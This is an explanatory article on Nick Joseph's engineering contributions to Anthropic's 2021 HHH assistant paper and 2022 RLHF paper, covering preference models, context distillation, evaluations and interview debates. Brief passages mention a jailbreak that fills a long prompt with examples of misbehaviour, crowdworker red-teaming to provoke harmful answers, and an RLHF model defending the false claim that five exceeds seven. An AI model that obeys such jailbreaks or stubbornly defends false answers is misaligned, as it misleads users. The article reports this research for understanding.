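# Nick Joseph and Anthropic's Early Alignment Papers, 2021–2022

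## What Nick Joseph contributed to the papers

Nick Joseph is a machine-learning engineer and the head of pretraining at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In 2021 and 2022 Anthropic published a series of papers on language models and their alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Joseph co-authored many of them, including the two that are the main subject here. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) and tried simple ways of making one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) then trained such an assistant on people's choices between pairs of responses. Joseph is credited in both papers with engineering work, helping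 to build the software that trained the models.

### Career

Joseph came to language models from robotics. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, recorded in May 2024, Joseph described spending years getting a machine to locate an object so that it could pick the object up and drop it in a box. Y Combinator's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future of AI* (2025) lists Vicarious, a robotics company, and OpenAI as Joseph's earlier employers. At OpenAI, Joseph worked on models that write code and found the work "shockingly easy" after robotics. Joseph said this was because very few people had tried it yet.

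Around the end of 2020, Joseph left OpenAI with the group around Dario and Daniela Amodei that set up Anthropic. Sources differ on whether Joseph was a co-founder. Wiblin introduces Joseph as one of the original co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, gives the number of co-founders as seven: the two Amodeis and five others, whom Lichtenberg (2026) names in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* as Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah and Jack Clark. Joseph's omission doesn't quite settle the matter, because the filing uses the word narrowly. It also leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has been at the company since its founding and who, according to the filing, is often called a co-founder. But Joseph told Wiblin about "when I first joined" and called Brown "one of the founders", so "early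 employee" is the safer description.

Joseph's job has stayed much the same since. When Wiblin described Joseph in 2024 as head of training, with a team of more than 40, Joseph clarified that the role covered only pretraining. In May 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic, and the company told reporters that Karpathy would report to Joseph, the head of pretraining, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*. Karpathy's new group was to use Claude to speed up pretraining research, as Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) also reported.

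### How the models learn

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Training means measuring how badly the model predicts the next token in a text, then adjusting the parameters slightly to improve that prediction.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Askell and colleagues pretrained their models on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, with about a tenth of the material being Python code. The resulting models continue text plausibly. When given a question, they may answer it or write three more questions, because both patterns occur in internet text.

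Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data to change how the pretrained model behaves. One kind starts from human judgements. People choose between two responses to the same request, and a second model, the preference model, learns to give the chosen response the higher score. Only the difference between the two scores matters. If one response scores *d* points more than the other, the preference model in effect estimates a 1/(1 + e^−d) chance that a person would prefer it, which is 50% when the scores are equal.

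Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train a model, called the policy. The policy writes a response, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. People supply the original comparisons, but the preference model can score far more responses during training than human raters could.

This division of labour has lasted. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still describes pretraining followed by a reinforcement learning stage, which now teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. In 2024 Joseph told Wiblin that pretraining had historically taken perhaps 99% of the computing power in many cases.

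### What a distributed training system does

The largest model in the 2021 experiments had 52 billion parameters, which was too many for any single processor. At two bytes each, the parameters alone fill 104 gigabytes, and training needs several times that for the intermediate quantities it keeps track of. An Nvidia A100, a leading chip of the period, held at most 80. Time is the other obstacle. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so

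6 × 52 billion × 400 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²³ operations.

One A100 running at half its peak speed would need about 25 years.

A distributed training system spreads this work over many chips. The simplest way is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group computes a change to the parameters, and every copy then applies the average of those changes. When a copy doesn't fit on one chip, the system must also split the model, either by putting different layers on different chips or by dividing the computation within a layer. All of these methods require chips to exchange data, and a chip does nothing useful while it waits for data from another, so "efficient" here mostly means keeping the chips busy.

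Joseph's first work at Anthropic was on one such method of splitting a model's training across processors. He told Wiblin that Tom Brown, who had done the same for OpenAI's GPT-3, put an eight-hour meeting in his calendar and wrote code while he watched. They lived in different time zones, so Joseph continued the work while Brown was away, and they met again the next day. According to the Y Combinator interview, which covers the same period, the small team wrote its own framework instead of relying on ready-made tools, built its own instruments to find where many machines together were losing time, and worked out how its cloud provider had laid out the data centres.

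Askell and colleagues wanted to know how each alignment technique changes as models grow, so they needed a family of models that differ in little except size. They trained seven, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. In all seven, the width of a layer is 128 times the number of layers, so the parameter count grows with the cube of the depth, at roughly 197,000 × (layers)³. The smallest model has four layers and the largest has 64. The team then fine-tuned these models repeatedly for different experiments.

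By 2022 the training workload had grown. Bai and colleagues collected new human comparisons and retrained both the preference models and the policies from scratch about once a week. They could not have kept that schedule with a slow training system.

### Who did what

Both papers end with statements of who contributed what. Askell and colleagues list six people as core research contributors (Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli and Ben Mann) and three as core infrastructure contributors (Tom Henighan, Andy Jones and Joseph). They describe Joseph as "central to building and maintaining" the efficient distributed system the company used to train its language models, and add that Joseph helped with the sampling infrastructure. Sampling means generating responses from a trained model, and the project needed a lot of it because the people giving feedback saw two new responses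 at every turn of a conversation.

Joseph built this infrastructure with much of the technical staff. Brown led the work in collaboration with McCandlish, who also led pretraining, as Joseph does now.

The alignment ideas came from people other than Joseph. Askell developed the idea of alignment as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Kaplan conceived and led the project, and he and Catherine Olsson wrote the long prompt that made a pretrained model act as an assistant. Bai ran the experiments on training preference models with public data, and Chen ran those comparing preference models with plain imitation of good examples. Six people, not including Joseph, wrote the text, and everyone at the company commented on it.

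Bai and colleagues describe Joseph's contribution to the 2022 paper in one sentence, writing that Joseph "helped design and build a framework" that let the team train both its language models and its preference models efficiently. The wording is weaker than in 2021, but it now covers the preference models, which supply the reward in RLHF. Others were responsible for the reinforcement learning system. Jones and Kamal Ndousse built its infrastructure and implemented the algorithm that updates the policy, while Dario Amodei led the effort to build and test it. Bai performed most of the RLHF experiments and many of those on preference models. Kaplan again conceived and led the project, and wrote the paper with help from several colleagues.

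The credits support the claim that the experiments ran on systems Joseph had a large part in building, but it would be wrong to cite either paper for his views on what a good assistant is.

### Why scale mattered to the founders

Anthropic's founders treated building training systems and working out how an AI should behave as one project. In a recorded conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one says the whole reason for scaling up language models was to apply RLHF to them, because earlier models "weren't smart enough". Another recalls that the scaling work at OpenAI took place within the safety team Dario Amodei had started there, partly because the team thought forecasting AI trends would get people to take safety seriously.

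"Weren't smart enough" shouldn't be taken too literally, because human feedback had already been used to train smaller models. In 2019, researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters, on human preferences. Bai and colleagues mention that work because a bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce negative sentiment in perfectly natural language. Other researchers had used human feedback to train models to write summaries. But these models lacked the breadth to be a general assistant, one that a person could ask for anything and judge on the answer. Askell and colleagues made this point in 2021, writing that alignment researchers once had a good excuse for not tackling the problem directly, since no general and highly capable system existed to study, but that this excuse no longer held.

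The founders were speaking years later, and people tend to remember their motives as tidier than they were. The 2022 results are better evidence. When Bai and colleagues trained models to behave well, only those below about 10 billion parameters lost some of their ability. A lab with only small models would have concluded that training for good behaviour makes models less capable, and Bai and colleagues warn against this extrapolation. That is an argument for having had large models in 2022, but it doesn't show that each later increase in size was equally necessary for safety research, and critics have pressed Joseph on this point.

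### Other papers from 2021 and 2022

Joseph's name also appears on other Anthropic papers of these two years, including the following.

| Date | Paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Working out what very small language models compute internally |
| February 2022 | *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* | Smooth overall progress alongside abilities that are hard to foresee |
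| March 2022 | *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | A mechanism that lets models pick up patterns from their prompt |
| May 2022 | *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* | The harm that repeated training text does |
| July 2022 | *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* | Whether models can judge their own answers |
| August 2022 | *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Provoking bad behaviour in order to study it |
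| November 2022 | *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* | Supervising models that may know more than their supervisors |
| December 2022 | *Constitutional AI* | Training on AI feedback guided by written principles |
| December 2022 | *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* | Using models to write tests of models |

These papers are large group efforts, so an author credit is not evidence that Joseph shaped the argument. Joseph has also been careful about claiming credit. When Wiblin asked which safety research at Anthropic was most pleasing, Joseph began with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, and immediately added that "this is not my doing".

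### What Joseph has said since

In 2024 Joseph said that the pretraining team makes a model that predicts the next word, then hands it to fine-tuning teams, who train it to act as people want. He said the usual aim was still a model that is "helpful, harmless, and honest." In the 2025 Y Combinator interview, he favored next-word prediction over rival training objectives because it has worked better in practice and because a model trained this way can generate open-ended text without further modification.

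Many people doubt that more computing power will keep producing better models. Joseph told Wiblin he thought this was partly because scaling is hard to do properly. If the engineers make a mistake, the bigger model fails to improve, and it is difficult to tell the mistake from a fundamental limit. The same problem affects any experiment that compares models of different sizes. A fault in only the largest model would have bent the trend lines in the 2021 paper, so the paper's evidence depended partly on the reliability of the training system.

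Joseph also thinks the field long undervalued this kind of work. Research scientists with doctorates used to design experiments for research engineers to run. Once training required large clusters of machines, the engineering became much harder, and many companies, including Anthropic, dropped the distinction and gave everyone the same title.

The sharpest part of the 2024 interview concerns whether someone worried about AI should do Joseph's job at all. Wiblin raised the argument of Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who opposes taking roles that advance the most powerful models because advancing them leaves less time to solve the safety problems. Joseph partly agreed and was sceptical of taking such a job merely to build career capital, but rejected the picture of safety and capabilities as separate tracks in a race, calling them "really intertwined". The example was an Anthropic study that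 got models to misbehave by filling a very long prompt with examples of misbehaviour. Nobody could have discovered that weakness before models could read very long prompts.

Wiblin reasonably replied by asking why anyone should train the next model when existing ones already offered more safety research than anyone had finished. Joseph agreed that there was plenty to do with current models, and that some of it had to start early because it takes years. He added that safety work becomes better targeted as models get closer to the ones people are worried about, and that a company at the frontier can set an example for others.

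Joseph also told a story about the launch of Claude 3 Opus. A critical research project had no one to do it, so he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and most of Perez's team spent two weeks working intensely on it. Joseph took this as a sign that the safety researchers wanted Anthropic to stay at the frontier. No doubt they did, but they had chosen to work there, and Mowshowitz's objection is about the effect on everyone else. Joseph guessed that if Anthropic vanished and its staff went to work for its competitors, those companies would not slow down or become much more cautious. He granted that if this guess were wrong, "we're probably doing something wrong".

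## The December 2021 paper: a helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Askell and colleagues published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* on 1 December 2021. The laboratory is the assistant itself. People can ask a text-based assistant for almost anything, so it can go wrong in many ways, and the team wanted to see as many of them as possible instead of studying one narrow system or a theoretical sub-problem. A general setting would also let them compare alignment techniques and save expensive ones, such as human feedback, for problems that cheaper ones couldn't solve.

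Askell and colleagues expected to learn something whether they succeeded or failed. An aligned assistant at current ability levels would be a baseline for studying more capable systems, and other researchers could try to break it. Repeated failure would show which problems were hardest, and it would be a reason to spend more on alignment and be more cautious about building and releasing larger models. Failure supports those conclusions only if it comes from the problem itself. The team concedes in a footnote that "we may fail in uninteresting ways", through their own limitations, and that it can be hard to tell which has happened. Success would also have limits, because they share the concern that aligning extremely capable AI will be a different kind of problem.

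The paper contains no reinforcement learning. The team tried prompting and several ways of training models to tell good responses from bad ones, but they did not train an assistant using the resulting scores. Bai and colleagues did that in April 2022.

### The three criteria

A helpful assistant clearly and concisely tries to do what the person asks, as long as that isn't harmful. It asks for details it needs and redirects people whose approach is wrong, such as someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, which is meant for programming a processor almost directly.

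An honest assistant gives accurate information and is calibrated, so when it claims 80% confidence, it is right 80% of the time. It must also be honest about its own abilities. This is hard because language models learn by imitating text, and a good imitation of a humble expert will include statements that are true of the expert but false of the model. Askell and colleagues mention a model implying that it can book a flight.

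A harmless assistant avoids offensive and discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences. Ideally it also recognises disguised harmful requests. What counts as harm varies between cultures and situations, and Askell and colleagues make whoever deploys an assistant responsible for defining it.

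The three criteria rest on a more abstract idea of alignment, the degree to which two agents rank possible outcomes in the same way. On this view the criteria overlap. If being harmed is never in a person's interest, and withholding something that is in their interest always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness are the same. Honesty follows as well, because people value it. The team kept three separate words because they found it easier to treat doing harm and withholding a benefit as different kinds of case, and because they thought honesty was important and distinct enough to name separately.

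By the same reasoning, Askell and colleagues considered a fourth criterion, "handleable", meaning that the assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions in the way people intended. This is close to what other alignment researchers call corrigibility. They thought it a good candidate but left it off the list. Of the four, it is the most directly relevant to whether people could correct a system that had gone wrong.

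They also admit that the criteria can conflict. An honest answer may hurt someone's feelings, for example, but they regard conflicts that concern only one person as superficial, since all three criteria ultimately serve that person's interests. Conflicts between people are more serious. An assistant that helps one person build a bomb harms others, and no AI can be fully aligned with two people who want incompatible things. The paper leaves open whether the interests that count should be those of the users, the developers or humanity at large, and how to combine them. The team also warn that efficient alignment techniques could serve censorship or oppression just as well, because they work with whatever values the developer picks.

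### The prompt

The simplest way to get a pretrained model to behave like an assistant is to show it examples in a prompt, the text it reads before the user's request. The model continues text in the same style, so a prompt full of conversations with a good assistant makes another good reply more likely. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of about 4,600 words, consisting mainly of 14 invented conversations. Two of the researchers wrote it ad hoc, without tuning it to any test.

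The GitHub user jareddk posted the full prompt as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It begins by describing an AI that tries to be polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable" and that doesn't let caution get too much in the way of being useful. In the conversations that follow, the assistant discusses salting pasta water, writes Python code, and talks through whether three weeks of tingling in one hand justifies a trip to the emergency room. When asked about the June 1996 election in Bangladesh, it first suggests looking the answer up because its memory is hazy. The person has no internet access, so it offers what it remembers and asks them to check it later.

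None of the conversations in the prompt shows the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. Askell and colleagues emphasise this because models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway. One conversation comes fairly close, as the assistant holds back under pressure, though not over a dangerous request. A person asks whether women should stay home and be housewives, and the assistant declines to tell people what they should do, then declines again when the person insists on "the right answer".

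### Context distillation

The models could process 8,192 tokens at once, and the prompt left only about 1,500 for anything else. Fine-tuning a model on the 14 conversations would free that space, but it has a different effect from prompting. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 will predict 64 next. Fine-tuning it on that list would teach it that such lists are common, but would not lead it to begin a new text with 64.

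Context distillation is the team's way of getting the effect of the prompt without the prompt. It fine-tunes a model to minimise the loss

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt and X is some other text. The original model is p₀, and it stays fixed, so p₀(X|C) is the set of probabilities it assigns after reading the prompt. The new model is p_θ, where θ stands for its parameters, and p_θ(X) is the set of probabilities it assigns with no prompt at all. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

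D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outcomes x, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. Suppose there are just two possible next tokens. The original model with the prompt gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the new model without the prompt gives them 50% each. The divergence is then 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. Training pushes it towards zero.

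The team ran the 52-billion-parameter model, with the prompt in front, over a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions and answers. At each position they stored the model's probabilities for the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. Then they fine-tuned models of every size to match those probabilities. A small distilled model was therefore trained to imitate a much larger one, which makes it awkward to compare with a small model given the prompt.

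Distillation did about as well as the prompt on many of the tests. It did better than fine-tuning directly on the conversations, but that advantage was much smaller when the team also gave both kinds of model a short prompt.

### Testing for alignment

Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 test items themselves, roughly 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. Each item pairs a request with a better and a worse response. Bai and colleagues reproduce one from the honesty set, in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. The better response admits to not knowing and suggests Google. The worse one claims to have done a Google search and gives a fluent explanation with errors in it, including a total of 270 electors. (That is the number needed to win. There are 538.)

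The models didn't write anything in this test. For a request q and a response a, the team calculated

log[ P(a|q) / P(a) ]

which measures how much more probable the response becomes once the model has read the request. The response with the higher value counts as the model's choice. Longer texts are less probable whatever they contain, and dividing by P(a) corrects for that. The correction mattered, since the choice of measure made a significant difference to the scores.

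Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. With it, scores rose and improved faster with size, including on harmlessness.

The team wrote the prompt before the test, so they can't have fitted it to the questions. But much the same people wrote both, and a prompt based on their idea of a good assistant should help on a test based on the same idea. Bai and colleagues later cited a finding that people average only 75% on these items, which suggests that many of the answers are hard to see or open to dispute. Their own preference models reached 86%, but on a test of human values, scoring above the human average mostly means agreeing with the people who wrote the test.

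The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found "a bit ironic" because the same models made things up in conversation. They explain that the honesty items probably track general capability more closely than the others, because they mix accuracy with expressions of humility and a willingness to point to better sources. They add that a major weakness of the items is that they don't account for what a particular model knows. On the election question, for example, "I don't know" is the honest answer only for a model that doesn't know.

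Readers disagreed from the start about what the trend with size meant. The poster of *[Linkpost] A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an online discussion of the paper, took it as evidence that stronger AIs have better internal models of human values, which a little training can connect to their behaviour. A commenter replied that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for thinking alignment is extremely hard, would have confidently predicted the same results. The poster conceded that the findings needn't change a pessimist's mind and called them "somewhat weak" evidence. Both sides expected larger models to get better at recognising what people want, but they disagreed about whether a very capable system would act on it.

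### Toxicity and truthfulness

The team took 1,000 sentence openings from an existing dataset, half of them labelled toxic, and had models complete each one 25 times. An automatic detector scored the completions for toxicity. Without any intervention, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt and context distillation both reduced it, and on the toxic openings they reduced it more in the larger models.

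The comparison gave the models different inputs. For the prompted and distilled models, the team rewrote each item as a conversation in which the user asks for a non-toxic completion and the assistant promises a non-harmful one, while the plain models received only the opening text. The measured effect therefore combines the prompt with an explicit request for non-toxic text. The test was also sensitive to small details. When models went on to invent a grateful reply from the user, average toxicity fell by more than it had with the prompt alone, so the team blocked such replies.

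The other outside test was TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans built from 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tried was truthful on 58% of the questions, against 94% for people. Larger models may do worse on this test because they imitate human writing more closely, including its misconceptions. Askell and colleagues used the multiple-choice version and found that context distillation slightly improved their largest models' scores.

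An earlier version of Askell and colleagues' paper reported results from what they later called a "very non-standard formulation" of the task. They corrected the error after Lin and colleagues pointed it out, and the corrected result is modest. They also found that using examples from TruthfulQA itself as a prompt helped much more than their own prompt did, and concluded that the problem was not a difficult alignment challenge on its own.

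The multiple-choice test also had a flaw. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without using the questions. In response, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) released a new version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. The flaw probably matters less for the 2021 results than for later ones. In the original scoring method, as Evans and colleagues describe it, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately, and the answer with the highest probability counts as its choice. The model therefore couldn't compare the options directly, but it could still have scored higher if it tended to give more probability to the way the correct answers are worded.

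### The alignment tax

An alignment tax is any loss of ability that comes from making a model behave well. The tax from prompting is easy to measure, because one can run the same test with and without the prompt. Askell and colleagues did this on two sets of Python programming problems, using models they had trained further on code. The smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models did noticeably better.

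On Lambada, where a model has to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size. Changing the formatting of the passages affected scores much more than the prompt did. So "little or no tax" is a fair summary for the large models, but prompting is a very light intervention, and the team cautioned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

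### What people preferred

The team also collected about 6,000 choices from contractors, who talked to two models at once and picked the more helpful and honest response at each turn. The team randomised the models' positions and slowed the faster model down so that contractors couldn't identify it by its speed.

They turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A model rated Δ points above another should win

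1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

of their comparisons, which comes to 64% for a lead of 100 points. The table shows how often contractors preferred each model to the next smaller one, when both had the full prompt, and the Elo gap which that single result implies.

| Larger model | Smaller model | Preferred the larger | Implied Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 810 million | 197 million | 66% | 115 |
| 2.7 billion | 810 million | 60% | 70 |
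| 13 billion | 2.7 billion | 66% | 115 |
| 52 billion | 13 billion | 55% | 35 |

The fitted Elo score rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of model size up to 13 billion parameters, then nearly levelled off. The smallest model did slightly better against the largest model (16%) than against the 13-billion-parameter one (13%).

Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the judging, because the contractors had only simple instructions and an incentive to finish quickly. That is plausible, but they didn't check it by repeating the comparison with better-trained judges, and most of the tasks people thought up may also have been easy enough for the smaller model. When Bai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison, the Elo gaps between models were smaller. They attributed this mainly to a change in how the models selected each next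 token, and perhaps also to the contractors having got used to better models.

Contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to the context-distilled model about 54% of the time. Askell and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that distillation loses some of the prompt's effect.

### Learning from comparisons

Prompting may only get a model to reproduce a blend of behaviour already in its training text, so the second half of the paper compares ways of training a model to tell good behaviour from bad. Imitation learning trains it on good examples alone. Binary discrimination trains it on correct and incorrect examples, such as code that passes or fails its tests. Ranked preference modelling trains it on examples ranked by quality, such as summaries of an article, where one may be better than another without either being correct.

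For both kinds of comparison, the team trained a preference model to give each text a score r, using the loss

log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the choice people made. If the good text scores one point higher than the bad one, that probability is 73% and the loss is log(1 + e^−1), or about 0.31. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the good text scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. A confident mistake therefore produces a large loss, while widening a gap that is already correct reduces the loss very little. A one-point difference in preference score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

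Preference modelling clearly beat imitation on all three ranked tasks: choosing the better summary, choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene (the HellaSwag dataset), and judging which of two situations is more pleasant. Its lead often grew with model size. On the six binary tasks, which were code correctness, Lambada and four sets of moral judgements, the two methods performed similarly. The team found this fairly intuitive, because imitation has to use either the few very best examples or a larger number of mediocre ones, whereas a preference model can learn from both good and bad examples.

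Only three datasets counted as ranked, so the comparison depends heavily on how the datasets are classified. HellaSwag has one designated answer per question, but the team counted it as ranked because that answer is only the most sensible of several. Its wrong answers are all machine-written, so a preference model might gain part of its advantage by learning to spot machine-written text. The result on code could also be specific to these models. Askell and colleagues note that a study of mathematics problems did find an advantage for a binary discriminator, and suggest that their own imitation models were harder to beat because they had already been trained on so much Python.

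### Preference model pretraining

Good human comparisons are expensive, so the team looked for a cheaper source of practice. They added a stage between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, which they called preference model pretraining, and built its data from judgements that people had already made online:

- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, in which the better answer had more upvotes or the questioner's acceptance
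- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comment threads, ranked by the upvotes on the final comment
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages from before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism

The extra stage helped most when there was little data for the final task. With 500 pairs of fine-tuning examples, it significantly improved models above about a billion parameters but did little for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, the gain was smaller. The benefit also carried over to tasks that had little to do with the websites, including the moral judgements.

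Binary comparisons prepared the model for fine-tuning better on average than ranked ones, which was surprising because ranked comparisons had done so well in the earlier experiments. The team converted each ranked pair into two binary pairs, which taught the model to label the better text "good" and the worse text "bad". Average accuracy was 5 points higher with the binary version after 500 pairs of fine-tuning and 2 points higher after 5,000, though results varied a good deal between tasks.

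The researchers propose that a model trained on rankings learns one detailed ranking, such as that of Stack Exchange voters, and has to unlearn it when the next task uses a different one. A model trained only to separate good from bad has less to unlearn. They tested this explanation on 676 made-up symbols in a random order, by pretraining models on increasingly scrambled versions of the order and then fine-tuning them on the original. More scrambling made the pretraining less useful, and beyond some point it was worse than no pretraining. Binary labels did about as well as a moderately scrambled order. This supports the explanation, although strings of symbols are very different from Reddit threads.

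Pretraining on the preference loss alone was usually worse than skipping the stage. It worked consistently only when the model was also trained to predict the text of the better example. Askell and colleagues suspect that without this second objective the model learns trivial cues, such as length. Bai and colleagues kept the extra stage for their own preference models.

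## The April 2022 paper: training an assistant with human feedback

Bai and colleagues used preference scores to train an assistant. They called this work "step one" and the 2021 paper "step zero". They worked on helpfulness and harmlessness and mostly left honesty aside, because they expected other methods to teach it better than human feedback could.

### Collecting the comparisons

Crowdworkers, most of them from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, held open-ended conversations with a model. At each turn they saw two responses and picked one to continue with. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or for help with a piece of text, and picked the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke harmful responses, such as toxic language or help planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful one. The team gave workers some guidance, such as that lying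 isn't helpful, but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The data came in three batches, as the models that workers talked to got better.

| Batch | Model in the conversation | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The context-distilled model with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, showing only the best of several responses (usually 16), as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
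| Online | A series of RLHF models, over about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

Most of the experiments use only the first two batches, which the team call the static dataset.

Quality control was light. At one stage about 20 people had produced about 80% of the data, and the team decided whom to keep by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who write well also judge well. When the researchers later labelled some comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The two figures measure different things, but Bai and colleagues call their own figure poor. They also noticed that workers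 often preferred responses containing broken web links, which the workers could have found by clicking them.

A model can learn from noisy labels if the errors aren't all in the same direction. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

### The training loop

The team trained preference models in all seven sizes. As in 2021, a one-point lead in score predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. On comparisons the models hadn't seen, those trained on helpfulness alone were very well calibrated, and those trained on both kinds of data were slightly under-confident. Calibration matters more here than in 2021 because the assistant now learns from the score.

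The policy starts as the context-distilled model. It takes a conversation that ends with a request, generates one response and receives a reward. The team used 137,000 prompts from the static dataset and 369,000 that a language model had generated in imitation of good human-written prompts.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) updates the policy by making a response more likely if its reward was higher than expected and less likely if it was lower. It also limits how much the policy gains from changing a lot in a single update, since one large step based on a noisy signal can ruin a model.

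The reward is

reward = preference score − 0.001 × D_KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

where the second term penalises the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is tiny. A KL divergence of 100 costs 0.1 of reward, and a difference of 0.1 in preference score only moves a predicted 50% preference to 52.5%. The divergence usually stayed below 100, and the team thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

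### Weekly retraining

A preference model is least reliable on the high-scoring responses that RLHF trains the policy to produce. As training continues, the policy's responses become better than nearly all those the preference model learned from, and its scores become a less accurate measure of their quality.

Bai and colleagues dealt with this through weekly retraining, which they call "online" training. Each week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained again. RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, so they kept several versions in use at once. The comparisons became harder to judge as the responses improved. The final preference model matched people's choices in 74% of comparisons in the base data, 70% in the rejection-sampling data and 67% in the online data.

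Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to those trained on the static dataset. But the online models also had more data and better training settings, so the team ran a controlled test. They trained two models with identical settings, using only helpfulness data. One was trained on about 44,000 base comparisons, and the other on the same number drawn equally from all three batches. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on all three batches.

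The team conclude that online training works. The test shows that comparisons between good responses are more useful for training than the same number of comparisons between mediocre ones. It can't show how much the weekly cycle contributed, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no reinforcement learning. The crowdworkers probably also improved during the project, as the team acknowledge, which would have favoured the later batches.

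### What improved

On standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and story completion, the two largest RLHF models beat the same models without RLHF at everything except trivia when the prompt contained no worked examples. With worked examples, they did about equally well. RLHF made small models worse, often severely. One reason could be that the data came almost entirely from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models were learning from judgements about text quite unlike their own, so the apparent threshold at around 10 billion parameters may not depend on size alone.

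The team also took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the same RLHF training, which contained hardly any code. The large ones got modestly better at writing short functions, but giving the original code model a prompt with a couple of coding examples worked better. For summarisation, the team tested only preference models and did not train a policy to write summaries. Large preference models trained on a mixture of summaries and conversations judged both as accurately as models trained on either alone.

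The team hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then had its own models answer the same prompts. To keep lucky answers from skewing the comparison, the team generated 17 responses per prompt and used the one its preference model ranked in the middle. Crowdworkers preferred the online helpful-and-harmless model's responses to the writers' about 57% of the time (56% in the paper's detailed account).

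The researchers warn against reading much into the comparison with human writers. Many of the prompts were "softball questions", and few resembled requests from someone who needed real help. The quality of the writing also varied, and one writer began an answer about fracking by admitting to not knowing exactly how it works. Crowdworkers otherwise rated the purely helpful model as more helpful than the helpful-and-harmless one, but it beat the writers only 51% of the time, so different prompts could easily have changed the outcome. When a researcher asked the helpful-and-harmless model whether five is greater than seven, it said yes and then defended the answer.

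### Helpfulness against harmlessness

To measure the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, the team trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of harmlessness data from none to all. A model trained on only one goal did much worse than chance on the other. One would expect this if the two goals favor opposite responses, since a model that has learned to reward compliance will score a response that helps with a robbery above one that refuses.

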